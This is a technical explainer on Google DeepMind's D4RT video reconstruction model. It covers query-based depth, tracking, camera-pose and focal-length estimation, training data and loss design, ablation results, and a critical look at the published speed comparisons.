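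The disadvantage is that nothing in the decoder forces related answers to agree. Two neighbouring pixels on a flat wall may get slightly different depths, and a smoothly moving point may appear to shake. Bi and colleagues found signs of this shaking in camera paths computed with OpenD4RT, the community reproduction. Their faster version calculates the camera pose only at every third frame and interpolates the rest. On Sintel, it reduced the camera rotation error between frames from 0.724 to 0.604 degrees, which they attribute to smoothing from the interpolation. On ScanNet, a set of indoor videos, the error rose from 2.159 to 3.503 degrees because the handheld camera turned too quickly for interpolation to follow.

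### What the colour patch adds

Guillaume Le Moing proposed the colour patch, which turned out to be very important. Zhang and colleagues measured its effect by training two smaller versions of D4RT, one with the patch and one without, and testing both on Sintel. Both versions had a ViT-L encoder and six decoder layers.

| Error on Sintel | Without patch | With patch |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 0.366 | 0.302 |
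| Depth, also corrected for a constant shift | 0.306 | 0.257 |
| Camera position (ATE) | 0.173 | 0.091 |
| Camera movement between frames | 0.031 | 0.028 |
| Camera rotation between frames (degrees) | 0.262 | 0.245 |

The patch reduced the depth error by 17% and the camera position error by 47%, but the errors in camera movement and rotation between frames fell by only 10% and 6%. The camera test is so small that a few camera paths estimated badly without the patch could explain much of the difference in position error.

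Zhang and colleagues suggest that the patch improves results because the colours around a point help the decoder match it to the right information in the scene representation and separate objects from their background. The second effect is visible in the depth maps, which have sharper outlines with the patch.

In a test of patches up to 15 pixels across, 9 × 9 patches gave the best overall results for depth and camera pose, though the errors were similar for patches up to about 12 pixels across.

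Many other networks, including VGGT, preserve fine detail with a Dense Prediction Transformer (DPT) head, which combines outputs from several encoder layers and gradually enlarges them to full resolution. For VGGT-Ω, Wang and colleagues tried replacing the whole head with small networks that process each token separately. Accuracy on benchmarks held up, but the depth maps had blocky artefacts, especially in outdoor scenes with sky or distant mountains, so they kept DPT's low-resolution layers and simplified only the rest. D4RT also avoids the full DPT head, but each of its queries includes a patch of original pixels to help with the detail that coarse tokens lack.

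### Getting sharper edges than the encoder's resolution

Because $u$ and $v$ can take any value between 0 and 1, a query can refer to a position between two pixels of the resized frame. The decoder can therefore produce a depth map at the video's original resolution, even though the encoder only processed 256 × 256-pixel frames. Zhang and colleagues tested four settings with the ViT-g encoder. The boundary error in the table compares edges in the predicted depth map with those in the true depth map, and lower is better.

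| Colour patch | Resolution of the depth map | Depth error | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 256 × 256 | 0.254 | 3.323 |
| From the resized frame | 256 × 256 | 0.218 | 2.254 |
| From the resized frame | Original | 0.217 | 2.266 |
| From the original frame | Original | 0.220 | 2.193 |

Adding a patch from the resized frame cut the boundary error by 32%. Querying more pixels while still taking the patches from the resized frame did not reduce the error further. In a 1920 × 1080 video, a 9 × 9 patch from the resized frame covers about 68 × 38 original pixels, so neighbouring queries have almost identical patches. The extra queries make the edges look smoother but add little new information.

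A patch from the original frame covers only 9 × 9 of its pixels, so it can show whether the queried point is on a strand of hair or on the wall behind it. Using this patch lowered the boundary error by another 3%. Zhang and colleagues call the drop significant, and their example images show cleaner hair and outlines, but most of the measured gain came from using any patch at all.

The overall depth error was nearly the same in all three settings with a patch. Zhang and colleagues explain that this average is dominated by smooth regions, where the patch has less effect. The patch also contains no direct measurement of depth. If a distant wire disappears when D4RT shrinks the frame, the patch can show that something is there, but the decoder still has to estimate its distance from a scene representation that may contain no trace of it.

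Zhang and colleagues write that the sharpest setting does not increase the model's computing or memory requirements, which is true of the encoder and of each query. But a full depth map needs more queries. One frame at 1920 × 1080 has about 2.1 million pixels, 32 times as many as a 256 × 256 frame, so the decoder does 32 times as much work.

Xia and colleagues trained Gen4P with separate resolutions for the encoder's frames and the colour patches. The encoder receives frames of at most 480 × 832 pixels, while the patches generally come from frames at their original size. The researchers also shrank the frames that supply the patches by varying amounts, so the model learns to use patches covering larger or smaller parts of the scene. On Sintel, Gen4P's depth error stayed stable across a wide range of query resolutions.

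## How tracks, depth maps and camera positions are read from queries

D4RT's decoder locates one point per query. Other outputs come from choosing the right set of queries and, for the cameras, doing some arithmetic on the results. Zhang and colleagues describe how to produce each of five outputs this way.

| Output | Pixels | Source frame | Target time | Reference camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track | One | Fixed | Every frame | Same as target time |
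| Depth map | All | Every frame | Same as source frame | Same as source frame |
| Point cloud | All | Every frame | Same as source frame | Fixed |
| Extrinsics | Coarse grid | Fixed | Same as source frame | Every frame |
| Intrinsics | Coarse grid | Every frame | Same as source frame | Same as source frame |

### Tracks

A full track takes 48 queries, all with the same pixel and source frame. The reference camera changes along with the target time, so each answer gives the point's position relative to the camera at that moment. In the swan example, suppose the person filming is walking towards the pond. The spot on the swan's breast is at (0, 0, 6) in frame 10 and (0.5, 0, 5) in frame 40, because the swan has moved half a metre to the right and the person has walked a metre closer.

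Keeping the reference camera at frame 10 removes the walker's movement from the swan's track. A biologist measuring how fast the swan swam needs this fixed reference, while software that draws a label over the swan in each frame needs the swan's position relative to that frame's camera.

Tracking every pixel of every frame this way would take 48 × 3.1 million queries, or about 151 million. Most would be redundant because the same spot on the swan appears in many frames. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm skips pixels that an earlier track already covers.

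### Depth maps and point clouds

For a depth map, all three times in a query are the same. The answer is the position of the point visible at the pixel, relative to the camera at that moment. The depth is the $Z$ coordinate of that position, so an answer of (0.5, 0.2, 2) gives a depth of 2, even though the straight-line distance to the point is about 2.07.

The older way to get a point cloud is to convert these depth maps into shared coordinates using estimated intrinsics and camera poses, so errors in the camera estimates carry over into the cloud. If the depths are perfect but the estimated orientation of one frame is off by one degree, everything 10 metres away in that frame lands about 17 centimetres from where it should, and a lamp post seen in that frame and another appears twice in the cloud. If the estimated focal length is 5% too large, a point 3 metres to the side of the camera's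 axis ends up 14 centimetres too close to the axis.

D4RT can skip this conversion. If the reference camera is fixed at frame 1, for example, the decoder gives the position of every pixel in every frame directly in that camera's coordinates. The calculation doesn't use an estimated pose or focal length, so errors in those estimates can't affect the points.

The network still has to account for the camera's movement internally, and it can get this wrong. The direct route may not be more accurate, since it was less accurate for VGGT. That result may not carry over to D4RT, which uses the same output for both routes, whereas VGGT has separate heads. Zhang and colleagues don't compare the two routes.

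The method in the table also repeats moving objects, so a point cloud of the pond can contain up to 48 copies of the swan. Bi and colleagues had this problem when they illustrated their results on a scene with moving people, so they showed the points from a single frame.

Another solution is to fix the target time as well. With target time 10 and reference camera 10, and source frames still taken from the whole clip, the decoder places every pixel where its contents were in frame 10. The swan then appears once, and parts of the bank that it hid in frame 10 get their points from frames in which they were visible. Le Moing and Sajjadi describe point clouds this way, as the result of freezing both time and the camera viewpoint. However, the result now depends on tracking. If the decoder wrongly estimates how far the swan swam between frames 10 and 40, the points from frame 40 will not line up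 with the rest.

### Camera positions

To find how the camera moved between frames $i$ and $j$, Zhang and colleagues take a coarse grid of pixels $(u_k, v_k)$ in frame $i$ and query each of them twice:

$$(u_k,\,v_k,\,i,\,i,\,i)\qquad\text{and}\qquad(u_k,\,v_k,\,i,\,i,\,j).$$

Both queries concern the same physical point at the same moment, $i$, and differ only in the reference camera. The two sets of answers therefore have the same shape, and the rotation and shift that map one onto the other give the relative pose of the two cameras.

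Moving objects don't distort the estimate of camera motion because the target time stays fixed. The spot on the swan's breast is at (0, 0, 6) from the camera of frame 10 and at (0, 0, 5) from the camera of frame 40, and the difference is entirely due to the walker's movement. If the second query had used target time 40, its answer would have been (0.5, 0, 5), and the fit would have treated some of the swan's movement as camera motion. D4RT therefore doesn't have to identify the moving pixels first, as MegaSaM does, and in principle it works as well on a street full of pedestrians as on an empty one.

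In practice, points on moving objects may still be harder. The second query describes the swan as it was in frame 10, seen from where the walker stood in frame 40. Nobody filmed that view, because the swan had left by the time the walker got there. The decoder has to combine the swan's position at one moment with the camera's position at another, and any error affects the fit.

The grid can be coarse because a rotation and a shift have only six unknowns. Three points that don't lie on one line would be enough if the answers were exact, and the extra points help average out errors. Bi and colleagues use a 16 × 16 grid in their implementation. Finding the poses of all 48 frames relative to one of them then takes 12,288 queries (48 × 256), compared with 3.1 million for a full set of depth maps.

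### Fitting one set of points to the other

For the fit, Zhang and colleagues use a method that Shinji Umeyama published in 1991. It extends earlier work by Wolfgang Kabsch, and many people know it as the Kabsch-Umeyama algorithm. Call the points $\mathbf{a}_k$ in the coordinates of camera $i$ and $\mathbf{b}_k$ in those of camera $j$. The task is to find the rotation $R$ and the shift $\mathbf{t}$ that minimise

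$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left\|R\,\mathbf{a}_k+\mathbf{t}-\mathbf{b}_k\right\|^2 .$$

Lawrence, Bernal and Witzgall (2019), in *A Purely Algebraic Justification of the Kabsch-Umeyama Algorithm*, prove that the following steps give the best possible answer.

1. **Centre both sets.** Compute the averages $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$ and $\bar{\mathbf{b}}$, and subtract them to get $\mathbf{a}'_k=\mathbf{a}_k-\bar{\mathbf{a}}$ and $\mathbf{b}'_k=\mathbf{b}_k-\bar{\mathbf{b}}$. This removes the shift from the problem, because the best fit always carries one average exactly onto the other. A fit that misses by a distance $m$ has a total error at least $n m^2$ larger than it needs to be.
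2. **Form a 3 × 3 matrix,** $M=\sum_k \mathbf{a}'_k\,\mathbf{b}'^{\,T}_k$. Apart from a constant factor, this is the covariance between the coordinates of the two sets.
3. **Take its singular value decomposition,** $M=VSW^T$. Here $V$ and $W$ are each a rotation, possibly combined with a mirror flip, and $S$ is a diagonal matrix of non-negative numbers in descending order.
4. **Compute the rotation,** $R=W\tilde{S}V^T$, where $\tilde{S}$ is diagonal with entries 1, 1 and either 1 or −1. The last entry is −1 if the determinant of $VW$ is negative, which would mean that $WV^T$ contains a mirror flip.
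5. **Recover the shift,** $\mathbf{t}=\bar{\mathbf{b}}-R\,\bar{\mathbf{a}}$.

The matrix $M$ appears because the error for the centred points expands to

$$\sum_k\|\mathbf{a}'_k\|^2+\sum_k\|\mathbf{b}'_k\|^2-2\,\mathrm{tr}(RM),$$

where tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on $R$, so the best rotation is the one that makes $\mathrm{tr}(RM)$ as large as possible. Lawrence and colleagues show that it can never exceed the sum of the three numbers in $S$, and that $WV^T$ reaches this limit. If $WV^T$ contains a flip, no true rotation can do better than the two larger numbers minus the smallest. That is why the correction changes the sign of the last entry and not one of the others.

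As an example, take four spots on a flat boathouse wall, 5 metres in front of the camera in frame $i$. Between the frames, the walker steps forward and turns to the left. Suppose the decoder gives these positions:

| Spot | From camera $i$ | From camera $j$ |
|---|---|---|
| Right | (2, 0, 5) | (4.0, 0, 2.0) |
| Left | (−2, 0, 5) | (0.8, 0, 4.4) |
| Top | (0, 1, 5) | (2.4, 1, 3.2) |
| Bottom | (0, −1, 5) | (2.4, −1, 3.2) |

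The averages are $\bar{\mathbf{a}}=(0,0,5)$ and $\bar{\mathbf{b}}=(2.4,0,3.2)$. After centring, the right-hand spot is at (2, 0, 0) in one set and (1.6, 0, −1.2) in the other, while the top spot is at (0, 1, 0) in both. The left and bottom spots have the same coordinates as the right and top ones with the signs reversed. Adding up the four products gives

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}6.4&0&-4.8\\0&2&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

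In its decomposition, $V$ is the identity matrix and the diagonal of $S$ contains 8, 2 and 0. The first two columns of $W$ are (0.8, 0, −0.6) and (0, 1, 0). The third has to be perpendicular to both, which leaves (0.6, 0, 0.8) or (−0.6, 0, −0.8), and because the third number in $S$ is zero, $M$ doesn't determine which. Suppose the software picks the negative one. The determinant of $VW$ is then −1, so step 4 reverses the third column and gives

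$$R=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0&0.6\\0&1&0\\-0.6&0&0.8\end{pmatrix},$$

a turn of about 37 degrees around the vertical axis. Without the correction, the result would still have fitted all four spots perfectly, because a flat wall looks the same in a mirror placed along it. But a bollard standing a metre in front of the wall would have ended up a metre behind it.

The shift is $\mathbf{t}=(2.4,0,3.2)-(3,0,4)=(-0.6,0,-0.8)$. It describes how coordinates change, not where the camera is. Camera $j$ is at the origin of its own coordinates, so its position in camera $i$'s coordinates is $-R^T\mathbf{t}=(0,0,1)$. So the walker moved 1 metre forward.

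Here the fit is exact. With real predictions, the two sets never match perfectly, so the method finds the fit with the smallest total squared error. Squaring the errors gives a few bad points a lot of influence. Bi and colleagues reduce that influence by weighting each point by the product of its two predicted confidences, one for each reference camera.

In step 5, an error in rotation also causes an error in position. If the points are 20 metres away on average and $R$ is off by half a degree, the camera's position can be off by about 17 centimetres, even if both averages are correct.

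The calculation needs no starting guess or repeated passes, and it always decomposes a 3 × 3 matrix, however many points there are. Bundle adjustment takes much more computation, but it makes all the cameras and points in a video consistent with one another, whereas D4RT fits each pair of frames separately.

### Focal length

For the intrinsics, the three times are equal again, as they are for a depth map, so anyone who already has full depth queries can reuse their answers. This time the $X$ and $Y$ coordinates matter. In the pinhole model of a camera, a point's distance from the centre of the image is the focal length times $X/Z$. D4RT measures $u$ as a fraction of the image's width, so the centre is at 0.5. For a point whose predicted position is $(p_x, p_y, p_z)$, this gives

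$$u-0.5=f_x\,\frac{p_x}{p_z}\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad f_x=\frac{p_z\,(u-0.5)}{p_x}.$$

The same steps give $f_y=p_z(v-0.5)/p_y$ for the vertical direction. Here $f_x$ is measured in image widths and $f_y$ in image heights.

Suppose the pixel at $u=0.75$ shows a point with $p_x=0.5$ and $p_z=2$. Then $f_x=2\times0.25/0.5=1.0$, a focal length of one image width, or 1,920 pixels in a 1920 × 1080 video. Half the image's width is 0.5, so the view extends $\arctan(0.5/1.0)$, or 26.6 degrees, to either side, giving a horizontal field of view of about 53 degrees.

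Each point on the grid gives an estimate of the focal length, and Zhang and colleagues take the median. An average would be less reliable, mainly because of points near the middle of the image, where $u-0.5$ and $p_x$ are both tiny and a small error in $p_x$ changes their ratio a lot. With the same camera and depth, a pixel at $u=0.53$ should have $p_x=0.06$. If the decoder gives 0.03, the estimated focal length doubles to 2.0. The same error of 0.03 at $u=0.75$ raises the estimate only to 1.06. Estimates of 0.98, 0.99, 1.00, 1.02 and 2.00 have a mean of 1.20 but a median of 1.00.

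The calculation uses one frame at a time, so it can handle a camera that zooms. Zhang and colleagues note that many earlier systems don't support intrinsics that change during a video.

The formula assumes that the camera's optical axis passes through the middle of the image, which is roughly true of ordinary video but not of video cropped to one side. If the axis meets the cropped image at $u=0.6$ and the true focal length is 1.0, the formula gives 1.67 at $u=0.75$ and 0.71 at $u=0.25$, even with perfect 3D points. Taking the median doesn't correct these errors because they aren't random. Fitting a straight line to $u$ against $p_x/p_z$ would recover both the focal length (the slope) and the centre (the value of $u$ where $p_x$ is zero), but Zhang and colleagues keep the simpler assumption.

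A pinhole camera also has no lens distortion. A fisheye lens bends straight lines, and no single focal length describes it. Zhang and colleagues suggest starting from the pinhole estimate and refining it, together with the distortion, in a non-linear optimisation, but they report no tests on such lenses.

### Unknown size

None of these methods gives lengths in metres, because D4RT's training objective ignores absolute size. Before comparing the predicted points with the true ones, the training software divides each set by its own mean depth. True depths of 2, 4 and 6 metres become 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and so do predicted depths of 1, 2 and 3. The network therefore gets no penalty for predicting a scene at half its real size.

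The network does get a penalty for inconsistent sizes. The mean covers queries with many different reference cameras, so making the scene larger from one camera than from another would raise the error. The camera calculation depends on this consistency, because rotating and shifting a set of points cannot make it match a larger or smaller copy.

Depths, tracks, point clouds and the distances between camera positions therefore share one unknown scale factor. Camera rotations and focal lengths don't depend on it. For example, doubling both $p_x$ and $p_z$ in the formula for $f_x$ leaves $f_x$ unchanged. One known length in the scene is enough to find the factor. If a door 2 metres high measures 0.4 units in the point cloud, every distance has to be multiplied by 5. The factor can differ between clips, so software that joins several clips into a longer reconstruction has to match their scales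 as well as their positions.

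## How the model was trained

D4RT learned to answer queries by training on videos that come with correct answers. In the first version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues named 11 public datasets and mentioned internal ones they have not identified. In the appendix to the CVPR version, they count 14 public datasets.

### Real footage, mostly of still scenes

Five of the eleven datasets come from real footage, and in four of those almost nothing moves. ScanNet and ScanNet++ show indoor rooms. For *ScanNet++*, Yeshwanth, Liu and colleagues (2023) laser-scanned 460 scenes at sub-millimetre resolution and matched the scans to photographs and iPhone video. The older ScanNet has noisier depth measurements and blurrier images, according to *Open-Vocabulary Online Semantic Mapping for SLAM* (2024).

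D4RT learned some of its geometry from datasets made with the kind of software it is meant to replace. One is CO3D, which Reizenstein, Shapovalov and colleagues introduced in *Common Objects in 3D* (2021). It has nearly 19,000 videos of everyday objects, with camera poses and point clouds. The point clouds come from COLMAP, the classical reconstruction software, and *Multiview Compressive Coding for 3D Reconstruction* (2023) calls them "inevitably noisy". Another is *BlendedMVS*, for which Yao, Luo and colleagues (2019) ran a reconstruction pipeline on photographs to get textured 3D models of cities, sculptures and small objects.

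If nothing in a scene moves, a depth map and the camera poses are enough to answer any query about a visible point. *Go-with-the-Track* (2026), a paper on controlling motion in generated video, gets accurate tracks from still scenes this way. But a network trained only on still scenes could ignore the target time without becoming less accurate on them, so D4RT also needs videos with known motion.

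The fifth real dataset, Waymo Open, does have motion. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes 1,150 driving scenes of 20 seconds each, with distances from lidar (a laser scanner on the car) and 3D boxes that follow each object from frame to frame. Waymo Open does not directly record how individual points move, but *Scalable Scene Flow from Point Clouds in the Real World* (2021) computes this from the lidar and the boxes. *DriveTrack* (2023) uses the same data to make long tracks. A car is rigid, so a lidar point on its door stays in the same place relative to the car's box, and following the box gives the point's path. This doesn't work for a pedestrian's swinging arm, which moves within the pedestrian's box.

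### Why tracks of moving points are mostly synthetic

Marking tracks by hand takes a long time. For the tracking benchmark in *TAP-Vid* (Doersch, Gupta and colleagues, 2022), following 30 points through a 10-second clip took about 3.3 hours of work, even with software that filled in the easier frames. D4RT uses 2,048 queries per clip in a single training step, and marking that many points at the same rate would take about 225 hours.

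Hand-marked tracks would also lack information that D4RT needs. Annotators mark a point's position in the flat image, without its depth, and only while they can see the point. D4RT also has to locate points that are hidden at the target time.

The other six datasets are synthetic: Kubric, PointOdyssey, Dynamic Replica, TartanAir, Virtual KITTI and MVS-Synth. A simulator can supply the labels because it has to compute where everything is before it can draw a frame. *Kubric* (Greff, Belletti and colleagues, 2022) connects a physics simulator to a renderer. A short script places objects in a scene and sets them moving, and the software exports the video along with depth maps, surface normals, object trajectories and camera parameters. These labels cover most of what D4RT's decoder has to predict.

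Kubric's objects mostly tumble at random. For more natural motion, *PointOdyssey* (Zheng, Harley and colleagues, 2023) animated people, robots and animals, using motion-capture recordings for the human figures. Its 104 videos average about 2,000 frames and 18,700 tracks. The software treats a point as hidden if the surface drawn at the same pixel is nearer to the camera. *DynamicStereo* (2023) introduced Dynamic Replica, which adds 524 videos of animated people and animals in indoor scenes. TartanAir, by Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), covers varied weather and lighting.

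Simulated video doesn't look quite like real video. *DriveTrack* reports that the point tracker TAPIR drifts on reflective surfaces such as car windows, and that synthetic datasets lack many visual artefacts common in real scenes. *Online Long-term Point Tracking in the Foundation Model Era* (2025) describes this gap as a limitation of most point trackers and proposes extracting tracks from 3D reconstructions of internet videos. Zheng and colleagues are less worried, because rendering has become much more realistic. They also improved existing trackers by retraining them on PointOdyssey.

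D4RT's training data includes real textures from rooms and streets and complex motion from simulators. The model also starts from VideoMAE weights, which were trained on real video. But none of the eleven named datasets combines real footage with 3D tracks on a body that bends, such as a person or a swan.

### What the internal data add

For the CVPR version, Zhang and colleagues trained D4RT with and without the internal data. The tracking score in the table combines the accuracy of 3D positions and visibility predictions. Higher is better for this score, and lower is better for the other measures.

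| Measure | Public data only | Public and internal data |
|---|---|---|
| Depth error on Sintel, corrected for a constant shift | 0.198 | 0.150 |
| Point cloud error on Sintel | 1.098 | 0.909 |
| Camera position error on Sintel | 0.077 | 0.080 |
| Camera rotation error on Sintel (degrees) | 0.204 | 0.177 |
| Tracking score, driving videos | 0.306 | 0.309 |
| Tracking score, first-person indoor videos | 0.264 | 0.310 |
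| Tracking score, people and objects in a studio | 0.284 | 0.329 |

The researchers conclude that D4RT's performance comes mainly from its design rather than from proprietary data. That seems right for camera position, which the proprietary data did not improve, and for tracking on driving videos, which improved by only 1%, possibly because Waymo Open already covers driving well enough.

The conclusion is weaker for the other results. Internal data cut the depth error on Sintel by 24% and raised the other two tracking scores by about 16% and 17%. Trained only on public data, D4RT had a depth error of 0.198, worse than π3's 0.163 and SpatialTrackerV2's 0.175, although those models also benefited from internal data. Zhang and colleagues did not retune D4RT's training settings for the smaller collection, and doing so might lower its error somewhat.

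### One training step

Each training step starts with a 48-frame clip, taken from a longer video at a random spacing. Taking every fourth frame, for example, makes a swan appear to swim four times as fast. The training software then applies the same random crop and colour changes to every frame. It chooses the crop's proportions on a logarithmic scale, so a crop twice as wide as it is high is as likely as the reverse. It removes all colour with probability 0.2 and blurs the picture with probability 0.4.

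The decoder then answers 2,048 queries about points whose true paths are known. About 30% of these points are near the edges of objects or of moving regions. The software finds these edges in advance with a Sobel filter, which measures how sharply depth changes between neighbouring pixels. Most pixels in an ordinary video show smooth surfaces such as walls and roads, so a purely random sample would include few of these difficult places.

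When Zhang and colleagues removed the preference for edges and moving objects, the model's average camera error on Sintel rose from 0.13 to 0.21 and its tracking score fell from 0.225 to 0.168.

The software picks the source frame, target time and reference camera at random, but in 40% of queries it makes the target time and reference camera match. They would match by chance in only one query in 48. Tracks and depth maps both use matching queries, so this trains the model more on the queries that users are likely to need.

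Depth-map queries are still rare in training because the source frame also has to match. If all frames are equally likely, about 18 of the 2,048 queries are depth-map queries, compared with about one without the rule. D4RT must therefore learn about depth mostly from queries that also involve a change of time or viewpoint.

### Measuring the error in 3D position

Once the true and predicted positions both have a mean depth of 1, the software applies

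$$g(x)=\operatorname{sign}(x)\,\log(1+|x|)$$

to both and measures the difference. The function compresses large values, and the sign keeps left distinct from right and up from down.

Suppose a point is at distance 1 and the model predicts 2. The error adds $\log 3-\log 2$, or about 0.41, to the loss. If the point is at distance 50 and the model predicts 51, the error adds $\log 52-\log 51$, or about 0.02. Both predictions are off by one unit, but the second adds only about one-twentieth as much to the loss. Without this compression, errors on a few distant hills could outweigh the errors on everything in the foreground.

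The loss still penalizes errors proportional to distance. A prediction that is 10% too far gives a loss of about 0.05 at distance 1 and 0.09 at distance 50, and the loss for such an error never exceeds $\log 1.1$, or about 0.095.

If the software applies the function to each coordinate separately, as the formula suggests, it shrinks sideways errors less than errors in distance. For a point 50 units straight ahead, the sideways coordinate is zero, so a sideways error of one unit becomes $\log 2$, or about 0.69. This is reasonable, since an image shows the direction of a visible point much more clearly than its distance.

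### The full loss and the confidence score

The decoder's other outputs have their own error terms. For one query, the total loss is

$$c\,L_{\text{3D}}-0.2\log c+0.1\,L_{\text{2D}}+0.1\,L_{\text{vis}}+0.1\,L_{\text{disp}}+0.5\,L_{\text{normal}},$$

where $L_{\text{3D}}$ is the position error just described and $c$ is the model's confidence. The remaining terms measure errors in the 2D position, visibility, 3D motion (displacement) and surface normal. Training minimises the average over all queries. The formula in the paper's appendix also has a separate confidence term with the same weight of 0.2, which appears to be the $-0.2\log c$ term written a second time.

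No dataset contains correct values for $c$. The model learns them because $c$ appears twice in the loss, with opposite effects. Raising $c$ makes any position error more expensive, while lowering it increases $-0.2\log c$. To find the best value for a given error $L$, set the derivative with respect to $c$ to zero:

$$\frac{d}{dc}\big(c\,L-0.2\log c\big)=L-\frac{0.2}{c}=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad c=\frac{0.2}{L}.$$

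The second derivative, $0.2/c^2$, is positive, so this is a minimum. The best confidence is 10 for an error of 0.02 and 0.5 for an error of 0.4. Overconfidence raises the loss sharply. With an error of 0.4, the loss is about 3.54 at a confidence of 10, compared with 0.34 at a confidence of 0.5.

The model can't measure its actual error when it answers, so it bases its confidence score on an estimate of that error. It learns to give low confidence to the kinds of points it usually gets wrong, such as those on a thin wire or far behind an obstacle. The estimate may be poor in a scene unlike the training data, so the model could give high confidence to a wrong answer.

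The loss multiplies the position error by the confidence $c$, so points with low confidence have less influence on the network's parameters. This limits the damage from noisy labels, such as those in CO3D, but it also means the model learns less from difficult points. The extra queries near edges partly compensate by making difficult points more common.

### What happens without each extra output

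To test whether the extra outputs help, Zhang and colleagues removed the outputs' loss terms one at a time. They used the same smaller model as in the colour-patch test, trained each version for 300,000 steps and tested it on Sintel. The first row gives the errors with all the terms, and the others show how much removing a term changed each error. A plus sign means the result got worse.

| Loss term removed | Depth | Depth, also corrected for a constant shift | Camera position | Camera rotation (degrees) |
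|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.302 | 0.257 | 0.091 | 0.245 |
| 2D position | +0.071 | +0.063 | +0.002 | −0.028 |
| Surface normal | +0.043 | +0.026 | +0.003 | −0.022 |
| 3D motion | +0.011 | +0.007 | +0.011 | +0.007 |
| Visibility | −0.003 | −0.025 | +0.012 | +0.022 |
| Confidence | +0.002 | −0.025 | +0.126 | +0.115 |

Removing confidence weighting more than doubled the camera position error, from 0.091 to 0.217, but hardly changed the depth error and reduced the shift-corrected depth error by about 10%. This is probably because a camera pose can be accurate if enough points are in the right place, whereas the depth error counts every pixel, including the difficult ones that confidence weighting makes count less in training.

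The 2D position and surface normal terms had nearly the opposite effect. Removing the 2D term raised the depth error by 24% but lowered the camera rotation error by 11%. The normal term probably helps because it describes how depth changes from one pixel to the next, which a single 3D position does not.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a slight trade-off between depth and camera pose but conclude that every loss term improves performance overall. The evidence is strong for the confidence, 2D position and normals terms. For 3D motion and visibility, most of the changes are small enough to be noise. The comparison also leaves out tracking, where those two terms seem most likely to help.

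### Computing time

The full model trained for 500,000 steps on 64 TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips, in just over two days. That is about 0.35 seconds per step and a little over 3,000 chip-hours. The learning rate, which scales each parameter update, rose to $10^{-4}$ over the first 2,500 steps and then fell gradually to $10^{-6}$.

Training used 2,048 queries per clip, so the decoder processed at least a billion queries in total. Other groups could not repeat the run exactly, even with the same computing power, because they don't have the internal data.

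## How fast it is and what the speed figures measure

Le Moing and Sajjadi write that D4RT "performed 18x to 300x faster than the previous state of the art". This range comes from a single table, where Zhang and colleagues compare how many points D4RT and two earlier systems can track at a given frame rate. The Decoder's news report, *Google Deepmind's D4RT model aims to give robots and AR devices…*, opens with only the upper figure, "up to 300 times faster than previous methods".

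### Counting tracks at a fixed frame rate

Zhang and colleagues found the largest number of points that a system could follow through a whole video without falling behind at each of four frame rates. Bi and colleagues, who later repeated the test, explain that at $f$ frames per second, D4RT has $48/f$ seconds to encode a 48-frame clip and decode all the tracks. That is 0.8 seconds at 60 frames per second and 48 seconds at 1 frame per second.

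The two earlier systems are SpatialTrackerV2 and DELTA, a tracker designed to follow every pixel of a video's first frame (Ngo, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024). All three systems ran on one A100 graphics processor. The last two columns give D4RT's count divided by each earlier system's count.

| Frames per second | DELTA | SpatialTrackerV2 | D4RT | Ratio to SpatialTrackerV2 | Ratio to DELTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
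| 60 | 0 | 29 | 550 | 19.0 | none |
| 24 | 5 | 84 | 1,570 | 18.7 | 314 |
| 10 | 408 | 219 | 3,890 | 17.8 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 5,770 | 2,290 | 40,180 | 17.5 | 7.0 |

D4RT's advantage over SpatialTrackerV2 is about 18-fold at every frame rate. Its advantage over DELTA is 314-fold at 24 frames per second, where DELTA produced five tracks, but 9.5-fold and 7.0-fold at the two slower rates. The published range takes its lower end from the SpatialTrackerV2 comparison and its upper end from the 314-fold result, leaving out the two smaller DELTA ratios. Across the whole table, the advantage ranges from 7-fold to 314-fold, excluding one row that has no ratio because DELTA produced no tracks.

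### Estimating the cost of a frame and a query

The table also contains enough information to estimate what D4RT's two parts cost. Following $M$ points takes $M$ queries per frame. If encoding takes $e$ per frame and a query takes $c$, then at the largest number of tracks the two costs use up all the time available:

$$\frac{1}{f}=e+M\,c.$$

At 1 frame per second instead of 60, D4RT has 983 more milliseconds per frame and tracks 39,630 more points, which works out to about 25 microseconds per query. At 60 frames per second, 550 queries therefore take 13.7 of the 16.7 milliseconds available per frame, leaving about 3 milliseconds for encoding.

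These are estimates, since Zhang and colleagues don't publish the two values. Two of the four rows are enough to calculate both, so the other two can be used to check them.

| Frames per second | Time per frame (ms) | Left after encoding (ms) | Tracks predicted at 25 µs per query | Tracks reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 16.7 | 13.7 | 547 | 550 |
| 24 | 41.7 | 38.7 | 1,547 | 1,570 |
| 10 | 100 | 97 | 3,880 | 3,890 |
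| 1 | 1,000 | 997 | 39,880 | 40,180 |

All four predictions are within 1.5% of the reported counts. The time per query is more certain than the encoding time, which ranges from 2.7 to 3.5 milliseconds per frame depending on the row used.

At 3 milliseconds per frame, encoding a clip takes about 0.14 seconds, as long as decoding 120 full tracks. The decoder accounts for most of the total time only when it produces more than 120 tracks.

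The 25 microseconds are an average over large batches that the processor handles in parallel, so a single query on its own would take longer. The average also depends on the software and the chip. Bi and colleagues' implementation, running on an H20 processor, takes about 9 microseconds per query by the same calculation. The estimates below use the 25 microseconds implied by Google DeepMind's table, so better software could shorten the estimated times severalfold.

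### Why the ratio to DELTA jumps

The same calculation for SpatialTrackerV2 gives a fixed time of about 4 milliseconds per frame, close to D4RT's, and about 430 microseconds per tracked point per frame, 17 times D4RT's. Because the fixed times are similar, the ratio between the two models hardly changes with the frame rate.

By contrast, a straight line through DELTA's results at 24 and 10 frames per second gives a fixed time of about 41 milliseconds per frame, plus 145 microseconds per point. This fit is rougher, because the line misses the result at 1 frame per second by about 12%, but it explains the 314. At 24 frames per second, a system has 41.7 milliseconds per frame, and DELTA's fixed time takes up nearly all of that, leaving little time to track points.

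A slightly different frame rate would have changed the headline ratio. At 25 frames per second, the time per frame is 40 milliseconds, so by this estimate DELTA would track no points and there would be no ratio to report. At 20 frames per second, DELTA would track about 60 points and D4RT about 1,900, a ratio of around 30.

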